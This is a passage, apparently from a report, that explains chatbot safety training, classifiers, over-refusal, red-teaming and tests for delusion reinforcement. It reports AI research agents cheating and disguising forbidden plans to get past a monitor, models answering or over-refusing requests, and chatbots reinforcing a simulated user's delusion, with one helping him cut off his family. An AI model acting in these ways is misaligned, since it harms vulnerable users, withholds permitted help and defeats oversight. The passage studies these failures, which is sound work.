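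Their method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will answer almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. They can repeat the critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.

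The second stage resembles RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model, which guides further training. People write the principles and judge helpfulness, but they no longer label individual answers as harmful.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human ratings of harm. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections. Part of its advantage may come from a change in how answers were rated. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told their raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas raters in the earlier project had rewarded evasive ones.

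A model that applies written rules is more consistent than human raters, but this helps only if it applies the rules well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if a principle is badly worded, or the model misinterprets it, the same mistake recurs in every comparison it affects. The survey also cites research that found basic AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, and that proposed mixing human and AI feedback as a remedy.

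OpenAI developed its own ways of training on written policy, including rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers divide a policy into clauses and reward the model according to how well its answer meets them. If the chatbot should refuse a request, for instance, one clause might require that the answer decline and another that it not lecture the user. An ordinary rater's choice between two refusals doesn't show which of these points decided it, but separate scores for each clause do. Developers can also change one clause without collecting new ratings for everything else.

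Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches a model to consult written rules before it answers. In constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, rules guide the training, but the chatbot doesn't necessarily learn to consult them. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. To create training examples, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, tell the model to consult it, and record the working and the answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same working and answer without it. The model can then recall the policy and reason about how it applies to a new request. Further training, using reinforcement learning, rewards the model for refusing when it should.

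### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Even a model that knows the policy can judge a request badly if its only options are to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI give the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge reliably from a distance. The request is phrased like an engineering exercise and might come from someone preparing a licensed fireworks display, but the answer could also help someone build a bomb.

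OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, treated the request as a technical calculation and answered in full, including a list of components. When the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused in a single sentence. Its answer depended on what it inferred about the user's intentions, and a malicious user can easily phrase a request innocently.

GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with a method called safe completions, also received the first version. It declined to give the specifications and explained why. It pointed the user to the safety standards for fireworks displays, the manufacturer's data and licensed technicians, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. This answer would give a professional some help without being of much use to a bomb-maker.

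Training for safe completions begins much like deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three kinds of answer. It can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline while offering an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the final reward is

reward = h × s

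where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy has an s of 0, and a minor one falls somewhere in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The following scores are invented to show how this works for a borderline request.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
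| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores makes a dangerous answer worthless however helpful it is. If the developers averaged them instead, full instructions would score 0.50 and a bare refusal 0.55, so training would do little to discourage the instructions. However, the last row shows that a minor violation can still score highest if it adds enough helpfulness, so the result depends heavily on how harshly the safety model marks such violations.

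To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The version trained on safe completions was safer on requests with unclear intent and, overall, about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were mild.

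The model's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scored 1, and an answer with safety education or general advice scored 2, so a model could gain a point just by explaining its refusals and suggesting something else.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. This is fairly strong evidence because the two versions had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, but OpenAI ran the study and chose the prompts.

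The released models differed more in how harmful their unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may account for only part of the improvement.

The change also required a new policy. OpenAI's old rules on wrongdoing required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions. Under the new ones, the model should consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it can give a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks how car thieves work. If the user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information. Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its February 2025 system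 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported a preference for answers that follow the policy and are also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

With safe completions, users lose less when a model misjudges a harmless request, but models still make that mistake. Reflection reports that Beam, averaged over harm categories and turns of conversation, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says Beam has the highest refusal rate for harmful requests among the open-weight models that offer the best trade-offs, but it also fails to comply with nearly one harmless request in five. The harmless requests in such a test probably resemble harmful ones, so users with everyday questions should meet far fewer refusals.

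Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, which researchers call the alignment tax. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning and adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting that text well. Raters did not like the answers any less after this change.

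Whether preference training makes a model less capable seems to depend on the model's size. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, it lowered the scores of small models on a wide range of tests but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models alone could therefore be misleading. The small models may have done worse because most of the answers in the training data came from the large models, making the data a poor fit for the small ones.

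These measurements are four years old, and they cover knowledge and reading more than the long coding tasks that many people now use chatbots for. According to TUN's *New Technique Helps AI Chatbots Stay Safe Without Losing Smarts*, researchers at North Carolina State University still treated the alignment tax as an open problem in 2026. They reported reducing it by locking the parts of a model most responsible for refusals while training the rest on new tasks. Outsiders can't easily estimate the tax in a commercial model because they can't compare the released model with a version without the safety training.

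### AI agents that design the training

For some faults, AI agents can now do much of the work of choosing among these methods, writing the training data and checking for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, unsupported claims, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

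Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agents then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program tested it on three to five public benchmarks and shared the score with all five agents. The agents could not copy answers from Claude or any larger model, so they usually built the training data from the small model's own output.

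Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so an agent could not win by fixing one form of sycophancy and ignoring the others. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

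The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure in simulated conversations of up to five turns. Broad scoring mattered because methods tuned on a single benchmark did not work on others.

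Sycophancy was among the harder problems. Of the agents' methods for reducing it, 98% trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. In two trials that tested parts of the set-up, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap, compared with an average of 85% for deception. The sycophancy and deception results come from different models and benchmarks, but they suggest that developers cannot yet train sycophancy away as readily as some other faults.

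Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On deception, the average human proposal closed only 20% of the gap, though the best one came much closer to the agents' result. The comparison was uneven because the agents saw their scores and could try again, about 150 times per failure, while the people submitted ideas without testing them. The human proposals also show how easily safety training damages small models. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability.

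In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some supervised safety training, but not most of what Anthropic normally adds. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the small set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the usual procedure uses more than 30 million. Much of the usual training presumably addresses behaviour other than the ten failures, so the small set could not simply replace it.

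The researchers found that agents had attempted to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. They caught the attempts largely by reading the agents' written reasoning, where an agent that cheated more carefully might leave less evidence.

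Benchmarks made this project possible because they gave the agents a result that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Many problems in safety research have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that when agents do research that people can't easily check, their work may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Several harms that matter to chatbot users are closer to this kind of problem. A benchmark can measure whether a model gives in to a false claim about arithmetic over five turns, but it is much harder to test whether months of conversation are reinforcing a particular person's delusion.

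## Screening conversations with classifiers

A fine-tuned model still answers some requests that it should refuse, and the developer has to train it again to correct this. Many companies therefore also screen conversations with safety classifiers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, justify this extra layer by saying that current training methods don't make refusals robust enough.

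### From a written policy to an action

A classifier enforces a policy that someone has to write first. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test its security, are part of some professionals' daily work, but Anthropic blocks them too until it has better ways of knowing who has permission. Low-risk dual uses include scanning systems open to the public, and benign uses include fixing known flaws. Anthropic isn't very worried about the low-risk group, but it blocks a large part of it as a "safety margin" to make it less likely that a high-risk request gets through.

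The developer then needs examples of what the policy allows and forbids. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples and the classifier infers the policy from them without being given it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the examples instead. They started with a constitution, a set of rules that, for instance, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these to make them more varied.

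The harmless examples matter because a classifier that has only seen the word "toxin" in harmful requests may learn to flag the word itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier whose policies are divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory is matched with generated harmless requests on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on their examples to serve as classifiers. One screened the user's message, and another screened the answer as the chatbot wrote it. The second learned to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that the system could stop an answer partway through.

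The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and keeping the pair that stopped the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations. A company has to decide for itself how many harmless requests it will refuse to stop an attack, and it may reasonably accept more false positives for biological weapons than for swearing.

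A company can block a flagged message, show a warning, or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who is slower than a classifier but can take more of the context into account. It can also pass the message to a weaker model. Anthropic passes flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message and try again or send it to a weaker model.

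Users may not know what set off the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document can trigger a switch to another model even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

### Guard models, written policies and activation probes

A guard model is a separate language model trained to enforce a particular policy. It needs only the text of a conversation, so a deploying firm can use one with any provider's model. Guard models can also be small. On average across seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. But if the firm changes its policy, someone has to produce new examples and retrain the guard.

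Other classifiers take the policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and gives a verdict. The operator of a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating by writing a rule. This flexibility can come with lower accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger version's accuracy as 46.3% on a test that supplied several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model got every policy right. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

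Later models cope fairly well with long policies. With 51 to 100 rules, the 8-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) judged 88.4% of cases correctly, and in 77.2% it identified exactly which rules applied. Models have more trouble with policies that depart from the usual idea of what is safe. *SingGuard* (2026) tested several models on such policies, and the best was right 76% of the time when a policy allowed something normally forbidden, but only 57% of the time when it forbade something normally allowed. The models seem to fall back on what they learned in training, which is a serious weakness if a firm wants to ban something new.

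A third type of classifier reads the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that preference training uses to turn scores into probabilities. A probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

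Probes can fail on text unlike their training examples. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Many probes average their scores over the whole prompt, so 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 barely change the result. Probes that used the highest score from any token or short stretch of text did better. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but at more than ten times the cost.

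The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a firm that uses a provider's API doesn't normally have. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) adds that checking every token is practical only if the developer builds the probe into the software that runs the model. A new model also has different activations, so it needs a new probe.

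### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers are the best-documented example of a screening system on a commercial chatbot. In more than 3,000 hours of testing on the first version, about 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained reasonably detailed answers to all ten. However, this version was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

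The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The researchers tested it on automatically generated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. With only Claude's own safety training, 86% of these succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training, so the 86% is not the success rate of ordinary malicious requests.

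The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for users who asked about chemistry. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that needs much less computing power. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate of serious failures but increased the computing power needed for screening by 50%. They then added a lighter classifier that checked everything first and passed about 10% of traffic to the more demanding one. The lighter classifier could flag exchanges on weaker evidence because a false alarm led only to a second check.

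In the final design, a linear probe checks traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. The team compared each stage of this work with a retested version of the older system.

| System | Computing cost of screening, relative to the older system | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
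|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, retested | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, though the versions and models differ.

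Anthropic says the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. But Cunningham and colleagues counted all refused queries, some of which were presumably harmful, so the rate for harmless ones is probably a little lower. The new design also accounts for little of the drop. When they retested the older system, it refused only 0.073%, probably because they had set its thresholds more carefully. The main advantage of the two-stage design is that it needs little computation.

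The final system may also be harder to defeat than the older one, but the evidence for this is weaker. The final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. If it were no better than the older one, it would still have had one failure or none about 12% of the time. Determined testers still find ways through such systems.

### When almost everyone is harmless

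When harm is rare enough, most flags are false alarms, as the earlier election example showed. To see what a company can do about this, suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

Harmful conversations flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

Harmless conversations flagged: 0.0005 × 9,999,000 ≈ 5,000

Share of flagged conversations that are harmful: 950 ÷ 5,950 ≈ 16%

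About five out of six flags are therefore mistakes. If only 100 of the conversations were harmful, about 2% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A filter with HaloGuard's benchmark false-positive rate of 4.3% would flag 430,000 harmless conversations. As with Beam's refusals, the rate in everyday use is probably much lower, but a company can't work out from the benchmark alone how many of its users a guard will annoy.

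A company's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. A 16% chance of harm may justify a second check or a switch to a weaker model, especially if the potential harm is a biological weapon, but it doesn't justify closing someone's account or calling the police. Human reviewers could examine the flags first, but 5,950 conversations at five minutes each would take them about 500 hours.

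A second classifier can remove most of the harmless conversations that the first one flagged. If it kept 95% of the 950 harmful conversations and only 2% of the 5,000 harmless ones, about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. The two classifiers have to make different mistakes, because the second adds little if both flag the same toxicology homework. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did, which may explain why the probe and the classifier work well together.

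It is also hard to know whether a filter catches 95% of rare harms. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one harmful conversation on average. A company would have to label an enormous number of conversations to find enough harmful ones to measure what the filter misses. Companies rely instead on artificial attacks, which may differ from what malicious users write.

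### Whom the errors affect

An average refusal rate of 0.05% could mean that every user gets one refusal in 2,000 conversations, or that a few toxicologists get them constantly. Fable 5 was closer to the second case. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People with questions about symptoms or lab results gained the most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

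Strict screening can also make a model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to another model.

Accuracy also varies by language. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards on conversations in English and ten African languages, measuring accuracy by F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 97 when both the policy and the conversation were in English, 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 78 when both were. The larger version's score fell from 95 to 52. PolyGuard, a guard built for many languages, scored only about 60 in all three settings. The researchers used machine translation for the African-language text and discarded the worst translations, but remaining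 errors may account for part of the decline.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared the classifier Qwen Guard with human judges on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. They agreed every time in Korean and 70% of the time in Swahili. The judges read Korean translations of the answers, which may have favoured Korean.

Such tests also depend on labels that people dispute. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived a test from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions and had five language models label the examples. They kept only examples on which at least four models agreed, yet human annotators agreed with the final labels just 81.6% of the time. Some of a guard's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable judgements.

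Classifiers also flag harmless text. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, cites a study in which Perspective was significantly more likely to rate text as toxic if it was in German. Tests of chatbot guards have focused less on dialects, but a 2019 study gives reason to worry about them. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

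### Drift, cost and delay

A classifier can become less accurate after launch, as users bring new topics, new slang or longer documents. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that this failure is silent. If accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the software reports no error, and the company finds out only when someone labels recent conversations and compares those labels with the classifier's.

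Leong tested a cheaper warning system that monitors the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal use and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. In constructed tests, it detected about 87% of the changes. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 messages on average. The changes were drastic, since most of the new messages were harmful and the reference messages were not. Gradual drift would probably be harder to detect. On more varied traffic, the system gave over five times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it. An alarm only means that the scores have changed, so people still have to check whether the classifier has become less accurate.

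Screening can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI says it used as much as 16% of its total compute in some recent launches on models that reason about safety policy. The company often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant conversations, and a reasoning model reviews only those. Sometimes the reasoning model runs while the user reads the answer, which avoids a delay but may let the user see harmful text before the system intervenes.

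Small guards already run quickly on current hardware. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip they are designing could return a guard's result in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current high-end processor. The current processor would therefore take at most about 40 milliseconds, which a person chatting would hardly notice. The delay matters more for an AI agent that has to wait for a check before each of several thousand actions.

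### Estimating a user's age

Some companies also use age prediction, which estimates whether a user is a minor from signals such as their stated age and how they use the product. The company can then apply stricter rules to minors on subjects such as sex and self-harm. OpenAI announced plans for such a system in September 2025 and said that ChatGPT would treat users as minors when their age was in doubt.

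Minors are much more common than people trying to build weapons, so flagging a user as a minor is more likely to be right. Suppose that 10% of a million users are under 18, and that the classifier identifies 90% of them and mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would flag 135,000 accounts, two thirds of them correctly. The 45,000 adults flagged by mistake could prove their age, though they might have to hand over an identity document. The 10,000 minors it misses would get the adult version, and few would have a reason to report the mistake.

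## Testing whether a chatbot is safe

Training and screening both let some harmful answers through and block some harmless ones. To find out how many, companies test their chatbots before release and sample real conversations afterwards. They often report the result as a single percentage, which depends on the design of the test as well as the chatbot's behaviour.

### How a safety score is made

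Whoever builds a test has to collect prompts, decide how many answers to take from the model for each one, and choose a grader and a scoring rule. The grader can be a person or a language model with written instructions. The number of answers matters because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 risky prompts, and 30 of the answers are harmful. A strict grader catches 95% of the harmful answers but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. A lenient grader catches 60% of the harmful answers and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

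Strict grader: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 970 = 77 answers, or 7.7%

Lenient grader: 0.60 × 30 + 0.005 × 970 ≈ 23 answers, or 2.3%

With the strict grader, the chatbot looks more than three times as dangerous, although its answers are the same.

The scoring rule can change the result even more. A tester might take ten answers per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful. If every prompt has a 3% chance of a harmful answer on each try, the failure rate becomes 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If instead 3% of prompts fail every time and the others never do, it stays at 3%. Real chatbots probably fall in between. Gehman and colleagues' 50% toxicity rate for GPT-3 was scored this way, using the worst of 25 continuations. Counting the worst answer makes sense for bomb instructions, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. For rudeness, the average is closer to what users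 experience.

Human graders are slow, so most large tests use models to grade the answers. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that model graders overrate answers and miss failures that human experts notice, especially on the points most relevant to harm. A tester can take the majority verdict of several graders. If three graders are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 90% of the time when they all misjudge the same answers.

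### Tests with single questions

In the simplest harm test, testers ask one dangerous question and record whether the chatbot helps. HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of such questions. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on them, so testers also need harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. In 2024, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious. In their tests, chatbots that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which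 suggests that some apparent gains in safety came from general caution.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) combines 15 public tests, with 12,538 prompts in total, to compare small open-weight models with versions that other people had fine-tuned. It scores each model on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests and general ability, then averages the four scores.

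A model's average score can hide large drops on individual tests. One version, fine-tuned for coding, scored 3.1 points lower than the original on harmful requests, 2.1 lower on cyberattacks and 12.4 lower on general ability. Its average fell by only 1.2 points because it also accepted far more harmless requests, which raised its score on that test by 12.6. Another version, for cybersecurity work, had a higher average than the original even though it did worse on harmful requests and much worse on general ability. A firm choosing a model should therefore look at the separate scores.

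### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or models try to make a chatbot misbehave and change their approach when it refuses, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. They might claim to be a nurse, split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts or build up to it over ten messages. Prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests and safety findings for that model, has separate sections on fixed jailbreaks and jailbreaks that take several turns.

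Red-teaming is good at finding failures but poor at measuring how common they are, because the result depends on effort. If an attack works once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times will probably see it fail every time, but one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Two companies' attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had similar skill, time and access. Finding nothing is much stronger evidence of safety after 3,000 hours of paid attempts, as in the test of Anthropic's classifiers, than after an afternoon.

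Failures found in testing can be useful even without a reliable estimate of how often they occur, because the company can fix them before release. OpenAI changed the point at which GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after it found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak.

### Five chatbots in a delusional conversation

Single questions and most red-teaming cannot show whether a chatbot will gradually reinforce a user's delusion, so researchers have written longer tests. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each, and a model graded the responses. The models tended to do badly when the harm was indirect. All of them did poorly in one scenario where the user was planning a cult but described it as a commune or retreat.

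Twelve turns is short compared with the conversations in which people have been harmed. Moore and colleagues collected 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a few very long conversations contained a large share of the messages.

Nicholls and colleagues tested chatbots using a long conversation between a researcher and GPT-5.0 Instant. The researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team based the story on published cases and advice from psychiatrists. Over 116 turns, GPT-5.0 Instant took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

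The researchers then gave this conversation to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's side itself. They followed it with one of 16 test messages from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. They also tested twelve of these messages after only the first 50 turns and with no earlier conversation. Human graders scored each answer from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help.

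| Model | Average risk | Average safety | As the conversation grew longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. When asked about consciousness at the start, it replied that it had none, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". Grok was already risky at the first message. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok gave him a practical plan for doing so.

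Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective after reading the same conversation. They often accepted responsibility for the earlier replies presented as their own, and used the relationship to persuade Lee to get help. A short test would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and missed some of what the two safer models did well.

A chatbot's tendency to build on its own earlier replies can therefore be avoided. But a newer model can still get worse as a conversation goes on, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

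The large gap between the two groups in the study by Nicholls and colleagues is convincing, but the smaller differences are less so. The study used one story and usually collected one answer per test message. As a check, the researchers collected five more answers to two of the messages. Claude's answers were consistent, while Grok affirmed veiled suicidal thoughts in four answers and hedged in one. The graders didn't know which model they were judging, and they agreed well on the answers that several of them scored, but only one person scored 135 of the 195 answers.

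The study also can't show how often each model would lead a user into such a conversation. GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the chatbot's side of the conversation, and a safer model might have stopped Lee much earlier. *DelusionEval*, which replays real conversations, has the same problem, because the user's next message always comes from the original log, whatever the tested chatbot replied.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The small number of models is a fair objection. The adaptive script matters less because all five models received the same text. The criticism about delusions seems overstated, since Lee's chatbot claimed to be conscious and became his partner in the delusion.

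### Measuring real conversations

Simulated conversations can't show how many users are in trouble, so a company has to look at its users' real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and reported how much an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's answers.

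| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
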